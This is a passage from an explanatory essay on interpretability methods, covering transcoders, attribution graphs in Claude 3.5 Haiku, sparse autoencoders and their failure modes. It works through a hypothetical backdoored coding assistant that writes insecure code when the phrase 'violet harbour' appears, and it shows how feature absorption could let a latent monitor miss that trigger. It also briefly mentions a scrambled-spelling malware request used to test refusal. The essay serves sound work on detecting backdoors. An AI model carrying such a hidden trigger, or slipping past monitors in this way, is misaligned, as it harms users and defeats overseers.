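For an error of 10%, this allows a share of 0.07% per layer in a three-layer network, but only about 4 × 10⁻²¹ in one with 60 layers. Standard double-precision arithmetic can't resolve a share that small, so the guarantee becomes useless. Truncation might still work well, as it did for the house numbers, but researchers would have to check it on examples. The guarantee also covers only the coefficients, and Dooms and colleagues leave a bound on the loss for future work.

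### The routes still open

Besides training polynomial models and converting existing models into them, researchers have tried approximating single layers by polynomials, splitting ordinary weights into simpler pieces, and training models in which most weights are zero. The table gives the largest model each method has been applied to in published work.

| Route | Largest model | Does it explain an existing model? |
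|---|---|---|
| Polynomial transformer trained from scratch | About 500 million parameters | No, it needs a new one |
| Conversion by fine-tuning, MLP layers only | 1.1 billion parameters | Only the altered copy |
| Polynomial stand-ins for single layers | Shallow image classifiers | Approximately |
| Parameter decomposition | 124 million parameters (GPT-2 small) | Yes, but the choice of pieces depends on data |
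| Weight-sparse transformers | Tens of millions of non-zero weights | Only in preliminary tests |

Even the largest of these models is about a thousandth the size of Kimi K2 Thinking. Nobody has decomposed Kimi K2 Thinking's weights, partly because few people work on this. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* counts only a handful of recent interpretability works that study this kind of multiplicative structure, and Riggs guesses that four or five people study tensor networks for interpretability full-time. He also argues that polynomial models need not reach the frontier to be useful, because companies might accept a less capable model for a narrow task, such as driving, if they understood it well enough to rely on it. He may well be right, but this approach would leave the most capable models unexplained.

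Approximating a model's layers with polynomials leaves the original model unchanged. *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form* (Belrose and Rigg, 2025) derives formulas for the polynomial that best matches a layer when its inputs are normally distributed. Quadratic approximations explained over 95% of the variance in the outputs of the paper's trained networks. However, real activations are not normally distributed, and the unexplained variance could include the effects of a rare trigger. Errors may also build up if researchers replace many layers at once.

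Parameter decomposition works for SwiGLU and softmax as well as for polynomials. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) writes each weight matrix as a sum of pieces, each the product of two vectors. A small network learns to estimate how much of each piece is needed for a given input. Training removes random amounts of whatever is estimated to be unnecessary and penalises any resulting change in the output. A second penalty keeps the number of necessary pieces low. The pieces have to add up to the original weights, so no part of the model is left out, whereas a sparse autoencoder misses whatever is in its reconstruction error.

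The method's drawback is that it depends on data. Training text determines how the weights are split and which pieces count as necessary, so a piece that matters only after "violet harbour" may never be separated from the others. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Riggs, 2025) applied the method to GPT-2 small and found pieces for concepts such as golf and basketball, but this is far from an account of the whole model.

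OpenAI's *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) instead trains models with most weights held at exactly zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections and people can follow them. For simple tasks in Python code, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar loss. OpenAI estimates that these models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of equal ability, a far larger increase than bilinear layers require. It has also tried training a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with learned maps between their activations, so that people could use the sparse model to understand the dense model's computation. Those results are preliminary, and any conclusion about the dense model would depend on how accurate the maps are.

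## How are circuits found in large models, and how much do they explain?

Nobody can yet read circuits from the weights of a large model, so researchers look for them among sparse latents. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) shows which latents are active at a layer, but not how they affect latents at later layers. For example, a latent for Dallas might be active at layer 10 and a latent for Texas at layer 15. The MLP layers in between are nonlinear, so the first latent's effect on the second depends on what else is active and can't be described by one fixed number. If a neuron computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), raising x₁ from 0 to 1 leaves the output at 0 when x₂ is 0, but increases it by 1 when x₂ is 1.

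### Transcoders

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by using transcoders, which predict each MLP layer's output from its input instead of reconstructing activations. The transcoder's latents replace the layer's neurons, and the only nonlinearity left is each latent's threshold. If latent s writes a vector d to the residual stream for each unit of its activity, and a later latent t reads along a direction e, then each unit of s's activity adds e·d to t's input, whatever else is active.

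In a cross-layer transcoder, latents also write to all later layers. At layer 3, for example, it computes

a₃ = JumpReLU(E₃x₃)

ŷ₃ = D₁₃a₁ + D₂₃a₂ + D₃₃a₃

where x₃ is the residual stream, a₃ holds the activities of layer 3's latents, and ŷ₃ is the prediction of the MLP's output. D₁₃ is the decoder from layer 1's latents into layer 3. Training minimises the squared error summed over all layers, plus a sparsity penalty. The penalty levels off for strongly active latents, so it pushes their activities down much less than the standard SAE penalty does.

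Cross-layer transcoders, whose latents write to many layers, produce shorter circuits. Given "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders produced a seven-step chain of Copenhagen latents, which the cross-layer version replaced with latents in layer 1. The shorter circuit is easier to follow, but Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that it can also hide part of the model's mechanism. In the ordinary transcoders, Copenhagen and Denmark latents reinforced each other from layer to layer. If the model does the same, the shorter circuit misrepresents how it works.

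### Building an attribution graph

An attribution graph shows how a model arrived at one output on one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues build the graph in several steps, which I'll illustrate with an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the sentence with "Austin".

Researchers first build a replacement model by substituting the transcoder's latents for every MLP layer. The transcoder predicts the MLP outputs imperfectly, so at each layer and token position they add an error node, which is the difference between the true output and the prediction. With these nodes, the replacement model exactly matches the original's output on the prompt being studied, but only because the errors are constants taken from the original model's run on that prompt. Error nodes have no inputs, and nobody can tell what they mean.

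Next, they freeze the attention patterns and the normalisation divisors at the values they had on this prompt. Everything between latents is now linear. The nodes of the graph are the active latents, the prompt's tokens, the error nodes and the likeliest outputs. The edge from latent s to node t is

(activity of s) × (weight of all linear paths from s to t)

The paths run along the residual stream and through the frozen attention heads. The edges into a latent add up to its input before the threshold is applied.

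A graph with two latents and one output is small enough to work out by hand. The numbers are invented:

- The Dallas latent has activity 2 at the token "Dallas" and writes (3, 1) per unit of activity.
- One attention head copies half of that vector to the last token.
- At the last token, the Texas latent reads along (1, 1), has a threshold of 1.5 and writes (1, 0.5) per unit.
- The score for "Austin" reads along (0, 1).

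The path from Dallas to Texas has weight 0.5 × (3 + 1) = 2, so the edge is 2 × 2 = 4. This is above the threshold, so the Texas latent has activity 4. Its path to "Austin" has weight 0.5, so that edge is 4 × 0.5 = 2. Dallas also has a direct path to "Austin", with weight 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 and an edge of 1. The score is 2 + 1 = 3, with two-thirds coming through Texas and one-third from the direct path.

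According to the graph, ablating Texas should lower the score to 1, and ablating Dallas should lower it to 0. Smaller changes can be less predictable. If the Dallas latent's activity falls to 0.5, the input to Texas is only 1, below the threshold, so Texas switches off. The score is then 0.25, whereas scaling everything down in proportion would give 0.75.

Real graphs can have millions of edges, even for short prompts, so the next step is to prune them. The algorithm scales the edges into each node so that their magnitudes add up to 1, then adds up the strength of every path from a node to the output. In the example, Texas has an influence of 2/3, and Dallas has 1/3 directly plus 2/3 through Texas. If an error node supplied a quarter of the input to Texas, a sixth of the influence on "Austin" would be unexplained. By default, the algorithm keeps the nodes responsible for about 80% of the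 total influence. This typically removes 90% of the nodes and 99.8% of the edges, but a pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

People then group latents with similar roles by hand. For example, in a prompt about the "National Digital Analytics Group", three latents respond to "digital" in different contexts, but the acronym depends only on the word starting with D. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping and found no method that covered all their cases.

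The last step is to intervene in the original model, usually by setting a group of latents to a negative multiple of its normal activity, and check whether the other groups and the output change as the graph predicts. With attention frozen, suppressing a latent is almost certain to change the latents it feeds directly, because researchers computed those edges from the same fixed weights. The main evidence therefore comes from effects two or more steps away, especially effects on the model's output. Ameisen and colleagues typically tried several ranges of layers for each intervention and reported the one with the largest effect.

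### Two circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million latents. Anthropic released Haiku in October 2024 as its lightweight production model. It was capable but not the largest model of its time, and Anthropic has not published its size.

The real graph for the Dallas prompt has the same shape as the toy example. Dallas latents activate Texas latents, which combine with latents for "capital" to promote "Austin". Direct edges also run from Dallas to "Austin". Suppressing the Dallas group lowered the Texas group's activation and left the latents for naming a capital largely unchanged. The model then gave other state capitals. Suppressing the latents for naming a capital made the model complete the sentence with something other than a capital.

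In the most convincing test, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas latents in the Dallas prompt and activated the California latents from a matching prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento". This swap should not produce that answer in a model that had only memorised a link between "Dallas" and "Austin".

In the other case, the model was writing a rhyming couplet and ended the second line with "rabbit" to rhyme with "grab it" in the first. Latents for "rabbit" and "habit", two candidate rhymes, were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line. When the researchers suppressed these latents and activated one for "green", the last word changed only if they intervened at the line break. They also activated the latent for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 other poems, and in 70% of cases the model wrote a line ending in the chosen word, often with a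 different sentence structure.

So words chosen in advance can shape a whole line. Lindsey and colleagues found latents for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, so it is less clear how often this happens naturally. The transcoder may have missed these latents in the other poems, or the model may not always plan. Anthropic's blog post, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, leaves out this qualification and describes Claude as deciding on the last word and then working out the sentence.

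### How much the graphs cover

Without error nodes, the replacement model has to produce the output by itself. Ameisen and colleagues tested this on an 18-layer research model. To exclude trivial cases, they chose tokens that the original model predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. With 10 million latents, the replacement model's top prediction matched the original's on 50% of these tokens.

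This figure does not describe Haiku, although people sometimes quote it as if it did. Haiku's transcoder had three times as many latents as the research model's, but its reconstruction error was higher, at 21.7% compared with 11.5%. It also needed more active latents per token, 235 compared with 88.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they say this is hard to quantify. The estimate doesn't extend to Haiku's behaviour as a whole, because researchers chose the prompts, many of them short and simple, and even the successful graphs captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. In one failure especially relevant to safety, researchers could not trace where Haiku's refusal came from when a user disguised a request for malware with scrambled spelling and capitals. Nearly all the nodes on the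 scrambled words were error nodes.

For 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues also ablated every latent in the graph and compared the results with the graph's predictions. The rank correlation between predicted influence and actual effect on other latents was 0.72. This is high enough to make the graph useful for choosing experiments, but the replacement model's response to a change diverges from the original model's over several layers.

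### Circuits from ordinary autoencoders

Researchers can also find circuits without transcoders. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, trained SAEs on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream at every layer of Pythia-70M, a model with 70 million parameters. They then estimated how much each latent affected a chosen behaviour.

One of the behaviours was subject-verb agreement. After "The teacher", the model should prefer "is", and after "The teachers", "are". Let m be the log-probability of "are" minus that of "is". A latent's effect is the change in m when the model reads "The teacher" but researchers set the latent to the value it has for "The teachers". Testing every latent separately would take too long, so attribution patching estimates all the effects together from the slope of m:

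effect ≈ (slope of m with respect to the latent) × (new activity − old activity)

For example, if a plural latent would go from 0 to 3 and the slope is 0.4, the estimate is 1.2. An estimate from a single slope can be inaccurate when m curves, so Marks and colleagues combined slopes from ten points between the two values. They kept the latents and connections with effects above a threshold.

To score a circuit C, they replaced everything outside it with its average over the dataset and computed

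faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

where M is the full model and ∅ an empty circuit. By this measure, fewer than 100 nodes explained most of the model's performance on agreement, while a circuit made of neurons needed about 1,500 to explain half. But the nodes included SAE errors, and removing the residual-stream errors severely damaged the model. The circuit that Marks and colleagues actually interpreted, for sentences like "The athlete that the managers like", had 86 nodes and a faithfulness of only 0.21.

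*Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B*, an interim report on a model over 100 times larger, omits error nodes because they can make a circuit look simpler when its SAEs are worse. A worse SAE leaves more information in its error node, so fewer nodes can reach the same faithfulness. The report uses only four SAEs, placed roughly ten layers apart in the residual stream, because at any layer the stream contains everything that later layers will use.

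It also selected latents jointly instead of ranking them one by one. It trained a mask that switched each latent on or off, to match the model's performance with as few latents as possible. One circuit reached 95% faithfulness with fewer than 20 latents. On every task, the masks needed fewer latents than the gradient method for the same faithfulness. In predicting the result of looking up a name in a Python dictionary, the gradient method never exceeded 50% faithfulness.

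The dictionary circuit relied on latents that respond to repeated tokens. If the name being looked up had appeared before, the model predicted a value, and otherwise it predicted an error message. To exploit this, the researchers wrote a dictionary with the names as values instead of keys, so that looking up "Ethan" should fail even though "Ethan" appears. The model gave 66% probability to the start of a number and only 8% to the correct error message. But the new prompt both repeats the name and reverses the dictionary, and either could have caused the mistake. Looking up an absent name in a reversed dictionary would separate the two explanations, but the post reports no such test.

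### What 95% faithfulness leaves out

I think the Gemma result is easy to overinterpret. The circuit uses fewer than 20 latents, but they don't carry out the task themselves. The original model still runs in full between the SAEs, with about ten layers of unexplained computation between one set of latents and the next. The post states that its circuits show which information the model needs, but not where or how the model computes it.

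The tasks also use templated prompts, which differ in only a few words. Ablation replaces each latent with its average value at that position, which preserves whatever all the prompts have in common. In the dictionary task, this would include that the text is Python code and that a lookup comes next. A circuit therefore has to explain only what differs between prompts. Real failures rarely come with a set of matching prompts, and building such a set requires a good guess about the cause.

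The faithfulness score compares only two answers. Suppose the full model gives "are" a probability of 0.6 and "is" 0.06, while the circuit gives them 0.006 and 0.0006. The ratio is ten to one in both cases, so the circuit scores 100%, although it almost never produces the right word. The score also uses averages over the dataset, so prompts on which the circuit is too confident can offset those on which it fails. This kind of faithfulness is close to sufficiency, in the sense used earlier for the coding assistant. It tests whether the selected parts are enough to reproduce a preference, not whether the explanation of how they do it is correct.

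### Regression instead of intervention

Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, propose a cheaper method called CircuitLasso. It runs the model on a set of texts, records the activities of the latents and predicts each later latent from the earlier ones by linear regression. If Zᵢ and Zⱼ hold the activities at an earlier and a later layer, it finds the matrix A that minimises

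‖Zⱼ − AᵀZᵢ‖² + λ‖A‖₁

The penalty sets most entries of A to zero, and the nonzero entries are the circuit's connections. The method needs no interventions and no gradients through the language model.

Yin and colleagues tested CircuitLasso on 16 small transformers with known circuits and on one real task. On average, its circuits differed from the correct ones by 3.16 edges, compared with 2.98 for a leading gradient method, but it took 16 seconds instead of 49. Most of its mistakes were missing edges.

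However, a regression finds latents that vary together, and two latents can vary together because a third affects both. In GPT-2 small, the method linked a latent for hunger and thirst to a later one for words ending in "-self". Yin and colleagues call this link spurious and suggest that the two ideas often occur in the same sentences. A user who found the link plausible would need an intervention to rule it out, which offsets some of the work saved by using regression.

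GPT-2 small is also the largest model in which they traced a circuit through several layers of SAE latents. They used the method on Gemma 2 9B only to choose latents at a single layer, which took 107 seconds, compared with 908 for the method of Marks and colleagues. Bigger dictionaries would need more computation, since two layers with 16 million latents each have 256 trillion possible connections. But each later latent has its own regression, so someone tracing back from one answer could fit regressions only for the latents they reach.

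### The missing half of attention

Attribution graphs show what information attention moved from one token to another, but not why attention selected the source token, which is sometimes the most important part of the computation. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later stops after the word "Aunt". The graph traces the model's output, "Sally", back to the earlier "Sally", but doesn't show that attention selected that word because it followed an earlier "Aunt". For a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traces the answer "B" back to the letter B in the list of options, but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct.

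The bilinear mathematics of the earlier sections could help here. If the activations x and y in the attention score xᵀWy are sums of latents, with activities zᵢ and directions dᵢ for x, and z′ⱼ and d′ⱼ for y, the score becomes

Σᵢ Σⱼ zᵢ z′ⱼ (dᵢᵀWd′ⱼ)

plus terms for the reconstruction errors. Each term shows how much one pair of latents raises or lowers the score. In the example, a large term might pair "the current word is Aunt" with "the previous word was Aunt". Ameisen and colleagues suggest attributing attention to such pairs, but warn that their number grows quickly. With 100 latents active at each position, one head has 10,000 terms for every pair of positions. Several heads may also share the work, in which case looking at any one of them could be misleading.

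### Tracing open models

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) made the method available for popular open models. The library, *circuit-tracer*, computes and displays the graphs, and lets users set latents to any value to test what they do. It requires trained transcoders, so most outsiders can trace only models that already have them. *Gemma Scope 2* includes transcoders for models with up to 27 billion parameters, but cross-layer transcoders only for models with up to 1 billion. Methods that don't use sparse latents have also been limited to models of moderate size. Yin and colleagues mention one from 2024 that was applied to CodeLlama-13B.

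The compute needed for training is a serious obstacle for academics, but probably not for the leading companies. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder with 5 million latents for Gemma 2 9B would take about 3,800 hours on an H100 GPU. By the same arithmetic, training one for a 60-layer model of width 8,192, with the same number of latents (30 million) and training tokens as Anthropic used for Haiku, would take roughly 400,000 hours. A company with 10,000 such GPUs could finish in under two days if it used them efficiently. It is less clear whether 30 million latents would be anywhere near enough, given how much they missed in Haiku.

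The time people need to interpret the graphs may be the first limit. Lindsey and colleagues report that when the method works, an experienced user can usually understand a graph within one to two hours, not counting the experiments needed to check it. At that rate, 1,000 prompts would take one person about a year.

### Why one graph is not a general mechanism

Every edge in an attribution graph depends on its source's activation and the attention pattern on a single prompt. Another prompt can produce the same behaviour through different latents. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", and no latent was active on all of them. When Lindsey and colleagues asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, 20 of the 27 latents in the shared groups were active in all three languages, but only 10 appeared in all three pruned graphs.

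Some mechanisms generalise. Haiku has a latent that is active when the model adds a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, and that promotes answers ending in 5. Lindsey and colleagues found the same latent active in a table of astronomical measurements and in a journal citation, where the volume number and the journal's founding date determine the year. Replacing it with the latent for 9 plus 9 changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998. This is much better evidence of a general mechanism than the original sum, but getting it required searching many texts and running a new intervention.

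One could instead look for connections that don't depend on the prompt. For two transcoder latents, multiplying what the first writes by what the second reads gives a fixed weight for the path along the residual stream. But millions of latents share a few thousand dimensions, and the resulting interference gives almost every pair some weight, including pairs that never occur together. In the 18-layer model, many such pairs were even among the one in a million with the largest positive weights.

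Ameisen and colleagues reduce the interference by adjusting each weight for how often and how strongly the two latents it connects are active together. Many more of the top connections then make sense. But if one latent always switches another off, the two are never active together, and the adjustment erases a connection that matters.

The same adjustment would hide the fault in the hypothetical coding assistant. A graph for an ordinary prompt would omit the latents for "violet harbour" because they would be inactive. The fixed weights might include a connection from the phrase to insecure code, among millions of meaningless ones. But if the phrase never appears in the text used for the adjustment, the corrected weight is zero. The circuit would be far easier to trace with a prompt that contains the phrase, but an investigator doesn't have one at the start.

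## How faithful, complete and repeatable are the decompositions?

An investigator might find a latent for insecure code in the coding assistant, and a circuit leading to it. The finding would be worth little if the dictionary left out important parts of the activation, or if the latent sometimes stayed inactive when the model was about to write insecure code. The circuit might also reach the right output by a method the model doesn't use. If a second training run produced a different dictionary, it would be unclear which one to trust. Researchers have found evidence of all these problems, mostly in models with at most 9 billion parameters.

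### What the reconstruction leaves out

The formula that Gao and colleagues fitted to GPT-4 dictionaries includes an error that remains however many latents are added. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) used published dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B and 9B and Llama 3.1 8B to study what such errors consist of.

If a dictionary merely lacks a latent for some direction, the resulting reconstruction error is roughly the activation's projection on that direction, which a linear map can compute. Engels and colleagues therefore looked for the linear map that best predicts the error x − x̂ from the activation x. Depending on the dictionary, this map explained 15% to 72% of the variance in the error, and they call the rest nonlinear error.

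In the middle layers of both Gemma models, larger dictionaries reduced only the linearly predictable part of the error. In an invented example, a small dictionary might leave 20% of the activation's variance unexplained, of which the linear map predicts 10 points. A much larger one might leave 14%, of which the map predicts 4 points. The nonlinear error is 10% in both cases. At some other layers, the nonlinear error shrank somewhat as dictionary size increased, though few dictionaries were available there.

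To test whether the linear and nonlinear parts differ, Engels and colleagues trained a new sparse autoencoder on each. The one trained on the nonlinear part left 59% of that part's variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear part, and its latents were about five percentage points less interpretable. These modest differences suggest that the nonlinear part contains fewer undiscovered features. Adding either part back to the reconstruction improved the model's predictions roughly in proportion to that part's size, so the nonlinear part is not harmless noise.

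Activating more latents reduces the nonlinear error but makes the code less sparse and harder to read. A better algorithm for choosing the active latents cut the total unexplained variance by 3 to 5% but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged. Reconstructions from the preceding attention, MLP and residual-stream dictionaries predicted 4 to 14% of the nonlinear error, so looking at several parts of the model together could explain some of it, though most would remain.

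Large dictionaries mostly fail on the same tokens as small ones, so a company could use a small dictionary to predict where a large one will fail.

### A latent that misses "short"

A dictionary can reconstruct an activation perfectly and still divide it up misleadingly. Suppose a model represents "starts with S" and "short" as perpendicular unit vectors s and t. Because "short" starts with S, the model's activation on that word is s + t. A natural dictionary has one latent for each vector. Both latents have activity 1 on "short", so the sparsity penalty is 2λ.

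Training can find a dictionary with a lower penalty. If the "short" latent writes along (s + t)/√2 instead, it can reconstruct the activation alone with an activity of 1.41, which gives a penalty of 1.41λ. The other latent must then be 0 on "short", and it is if it reads along s − t. Its activity is still 1 on other words that start with S. Both dictionaries reconstruct the activations exactly, so the misleading one has the lower loss because its penalty is lower.

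In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) use the term "absorption" for cases where a specific latent takes on the direction of a more general one. They trained a sparse autoencoder with four latents on artificial activations made from four features. When the features occurred independently, it recovered all four. When one feature occurred only together with another, the first feature's latent absorbed the second feature's direction, while the latents for the other two features stayed correct.

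The same thing happens in Gemma 2 2B. In a layer 3 dictionary with about 16,000 latents, latent 6510 seems to detect words starting with S. It is active on most of them but not on "short". Latent 1085 is active on that word instead, and on variants such as "SHORT". Latent 1085 is only about a fifth as well aligned with the "starts with S" direction as latent 6510, but it is about five times as active, so it contributes a similar amount of that direction.

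Chanin and colleagues then asked the model for the first letter of "short" and ablated the latents one at a time. Latent 1085 had by far the largest effect on the answer. When they removed the "starts with S" direction from latent 1085's output and ablated it again, the effect almost disappeared. The model evidently encodes the fact that "short" starts with S, but someone relying on latent 6510 would conclude that it doesn't.

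Absorption differs from ordinary feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary replaces one general latent with several specific ones. In another of the Gemma dictionaries, one latent detects words starting with a lowercase "l" and another detects words starting with a capital "L", and anyone who finds both can combine them. With absorption, the general latent looks complete, and its most active examples don't show the exceptions.

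Chanin and colleagues found absorption in all of the hundreds of dictionaries they tested, and it was more common in larger and sparser ones. Their measure probably underestimates absorption, because it counts a case only if the main latents are completely inactive and a single other latent has a much larger effect than the rest. Spelling is also an unusually convenient subject because anyone can list the words on which the latent should be active, whereas nobody has such a list for deception.

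Absorption could make the coding assistant harder to monitor. Whenever "violet harbour" appears in a prompt, the model prepares to write insecure code, so the phrase implies the behaviour just as "short" implies the first letter "s". If the dictionary has a latent for the phrase, that latent may absorb the insecure-code direction. A monitor that tracks only the insecure-code latent would then miss the insecure code that the phrase triggers, although it would still detect ordinary insecure code.

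### Different seeds, different dictionaries

Training starts from random numbers that depend on the seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested how much this matters by changing only the seed. They paired each latent in one dictionary with a latent in the other to maximize the pairs' overall similarity, once using the directions that latents read and once using those they write. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with cosine similarities of at least 0.7.

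Two training runs of a top-k dictionary with 131,000 latents on an MLP layer of Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their latents. Two runs of one with 33,000 latents on Pythia 160M shared 42%. Training more dictionaries still produced new latents. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a typical dictionary appeared in none of the other eight.

Some of the unshared latents were meaningful. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1. The most similar latent in the other run was active on word fragments, often in other languages. A single run therefore misses many latents that people would find meaningful.

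Google DeepMind told Paulo and Belrose that every dictionary in the original *Gemma Scope* started from the same seed, so similarities between its dictionaries at neighbouring layers may be partly due to that shared seed.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) give the most substantial reply in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 top-k dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2 and found that a latent reappeared, on average, in about 75% of the other runs. Roughly half of the latents were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of runs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. These figures look better than the earlier ones partly because the dictionaries were smaller, with 16,384 latents, and because two latents only had to write in similar directions to count as a match.

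The unstable latents also contributed little to reconstruction and next-token prediction. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable latents for every stable one, to compensate for the unstable ones being active less often. Even so, removing the unstable latents harmed both measures much less than removing the stable ones. About what the latents represent, 39% of the descriptions of unstable latents mentioned substrings, compared with 11% for stable ones.

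I don't find this very reassuring for safety work. The measurements are averages over ordinary text, so a rare latent hardly affects them. A latent for "violet harbour" would be rare and respond to a particular string of characters, so it would resemble the latents that fail to reappear.

Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that different training runs often learn different axes for the same region of activation space. If activity in a plane has no preferred direction, rotating a pair of latents within the plane gives an equally good dictionary. In an artificial dataset where 20 of the 100 true features shared a plane, training recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run, but latents for the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. In bilinear autoencoders, subspaces were also more stable than latents.

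In GPT-2, though, the unstable latents' directions had an effective dimension of about 60% of the activation's width. Two random subspaces of that size would overlap a good deal, so finding the same subspace in each run is less informative than it would be for a plane.

The share of unstable latents also depends on the autoencoder's design. Autoencoders with the standard ReLU and sparsity penalty had under 1% unstable latents in GPT-2, but they reconstructed activations less well than top-k autoencoders. A JumpReLU autoencoder with about 93 active latents had 4% unstable latents, while a top-k autoencoder that explained the same 90% of the variance had 12%. Gerasimov and colleagues also pooled latents from several runs and used those that reappeared most often to initialize a new autoencoder. After brief further training, it reconstructed activations nearly as well as a normal one and had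 few unstable latents.

### Random networks get good scores too

Many latents in these dictionaries have convincing descriptions, but that does not by itself show that they are features of the trained model. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, replaced the weights with random numbers of the same overall size, and trained sparse autoencoders on the resulting models. Llama 3.1 70B then wrote descriptions of 100 latents per dictionary and used them to judge which highlighted tokens had actually activated each latent.

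In Pythia 6.9B, the scores for the trained and random models overlapped. In the smallest models, the random versions scored lower than the trained ones, as in an earlier comparison on one-layer transformers. Scores were near chance, as they should be, on a control in which every occurrence of a token received fresh random noise instead of a consistent vector.

A random network can produce good scores because text is already sparse. Suppose that the input to a layer is a sparse sum of directions, x = Dz, where D holds the directions and z their strengths. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives

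Wx = (WD)z

The features' directions have changed but their strengths are the same, so a sparse autoencoder can still recover them. For example, if the word "lion" always enters the network as the same vector, a latent many layers later can respond to "lion" even though the network has learned nothing about lions. The description "the word lion" would predict that latent's activity very well. Real layers are nonlinear, but in small experiments Heap and colleagues found that random nonlinear networks also preserve this structure and may strengthen it.

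A good interpretability score therefore shows that a description predicts when a latent is active, not that training produced the latent or that the model uses it. The experiment also doesn't show that dictionaries for trained models contain nothing more than those for random models, a conclusion Heap and colleagues explicitly reject. In the trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts, while in the random models they mostly still responded to one or a few.

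Stability across seeds also distinguishes trained models from randomly initialised ones. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their experiment on a randomly initialised GPT-2, most of the stable latents disappeared, but the automatic descriptions could still score well. Interventions, such as replacing Texas latents with California ones in Claude 3.5 Haiku, also help because they test whether the model uses a latent.

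### The right output by the wrong method

*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the model's. Transcoders are trained to match an MLP layer's outputs, so they could be behaviourally faithful without being explanatorily faithful.

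In 2025, Chris Olah and colleagues at Anthropic described a toy model in which this happens. In a simplified version, a layer takes three numbers and outputs the absolute value of each, using separate neurons for each input. A faithful transcoder needs three active latents, with a total activity of 3, to reproduce the layer's output for the input (1, 1, 1). One latent that writes along all three outputs needs an activity of only √3, or about 1.73. If this input is very common, the sparsity penalty favours the single latent, just as it favours merging things that often occur together in absorption.

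Suppose the merged latent adds the three inputs, subtracts 2.5 and, if the result is positive, writes twice that amount to every output. For the input (1, 1, 1), it writes (1, 1, 1), which is correct. If the first input rises to 1.1, the layer gives (1.1, 1, 1), but the transcoder gives (1.2, 1.2, 1.2). An attribution graph for the original input would have no error nodes, yet it would show one combined computation where the model performs three separate ones. Comparing how the layer's and the transcoder's outputs respond to small input changes would reveal the mistake.

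This doesn't show how often real transcoders behave this way. The interventions on Haiku are evidence that many of its graphs are at least partly right, because a wrong mechanism would usually predict the wrong effects. But the interventions test only the changes that researchers try, and the predicted effects don't perfectly match the actual ones, so the graphs could still contain errors of this sort.

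More than one circuit may pass such tests, and a single circuit may be open to more than one interpretation. For example, a network that outputs 1 when exactly one of its inputs, a and b, is 1 could be described as computing "a or b, but not both" or "a without b, or b without a". Both descriptions are correct for all four possible inputs. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux and colleagues studied networks trained on logical functions like this one that were small enough to check every candidate explanation. They found both kinds of ambiguity.

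*Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) cites two research groups that studied the same algorithmic task and published contradictory explanations, both of which looked valid.

If two circuits explain the same behaviour and predict the same results for every relevant experiment, an engineer can use either. But the difference matters when the engineer wants to remove the behaviour, since a redundant circuit may take over from the one they ablate.

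### Accuracy plus description length

If several decompositions fit the model, researchers need a reason to prefer one. The obvious candidate is simplicity, but counting active latents is a crude measure of it, as absorption shows. Minimum description length offers a more principled one. It asks how many bits someone would need to send an explanation, followed by whatever corrections are needed to recover the thing explained:

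total length = length of the explanation + length of the corrections

A simple but inaccurate explanation needs long corrections, and an accurate one is itself long if it lists every case separately. For instance, a dictionary that memorised a billion activations would need only 30 bits to identify each one, but the receiver would first need all billion vectors. Judged by sparsity alone, this dictionary would be ideal because it needs only one active latent per token.

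Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey applied this principle to sparse autoencoders in *Interpretability as Compression* (2024), calling the result MDL-SAEs. On images of handwritten digits, the best dictionaries by this measure had latents for line segments rather than whole memorised digits or tiny fragments.

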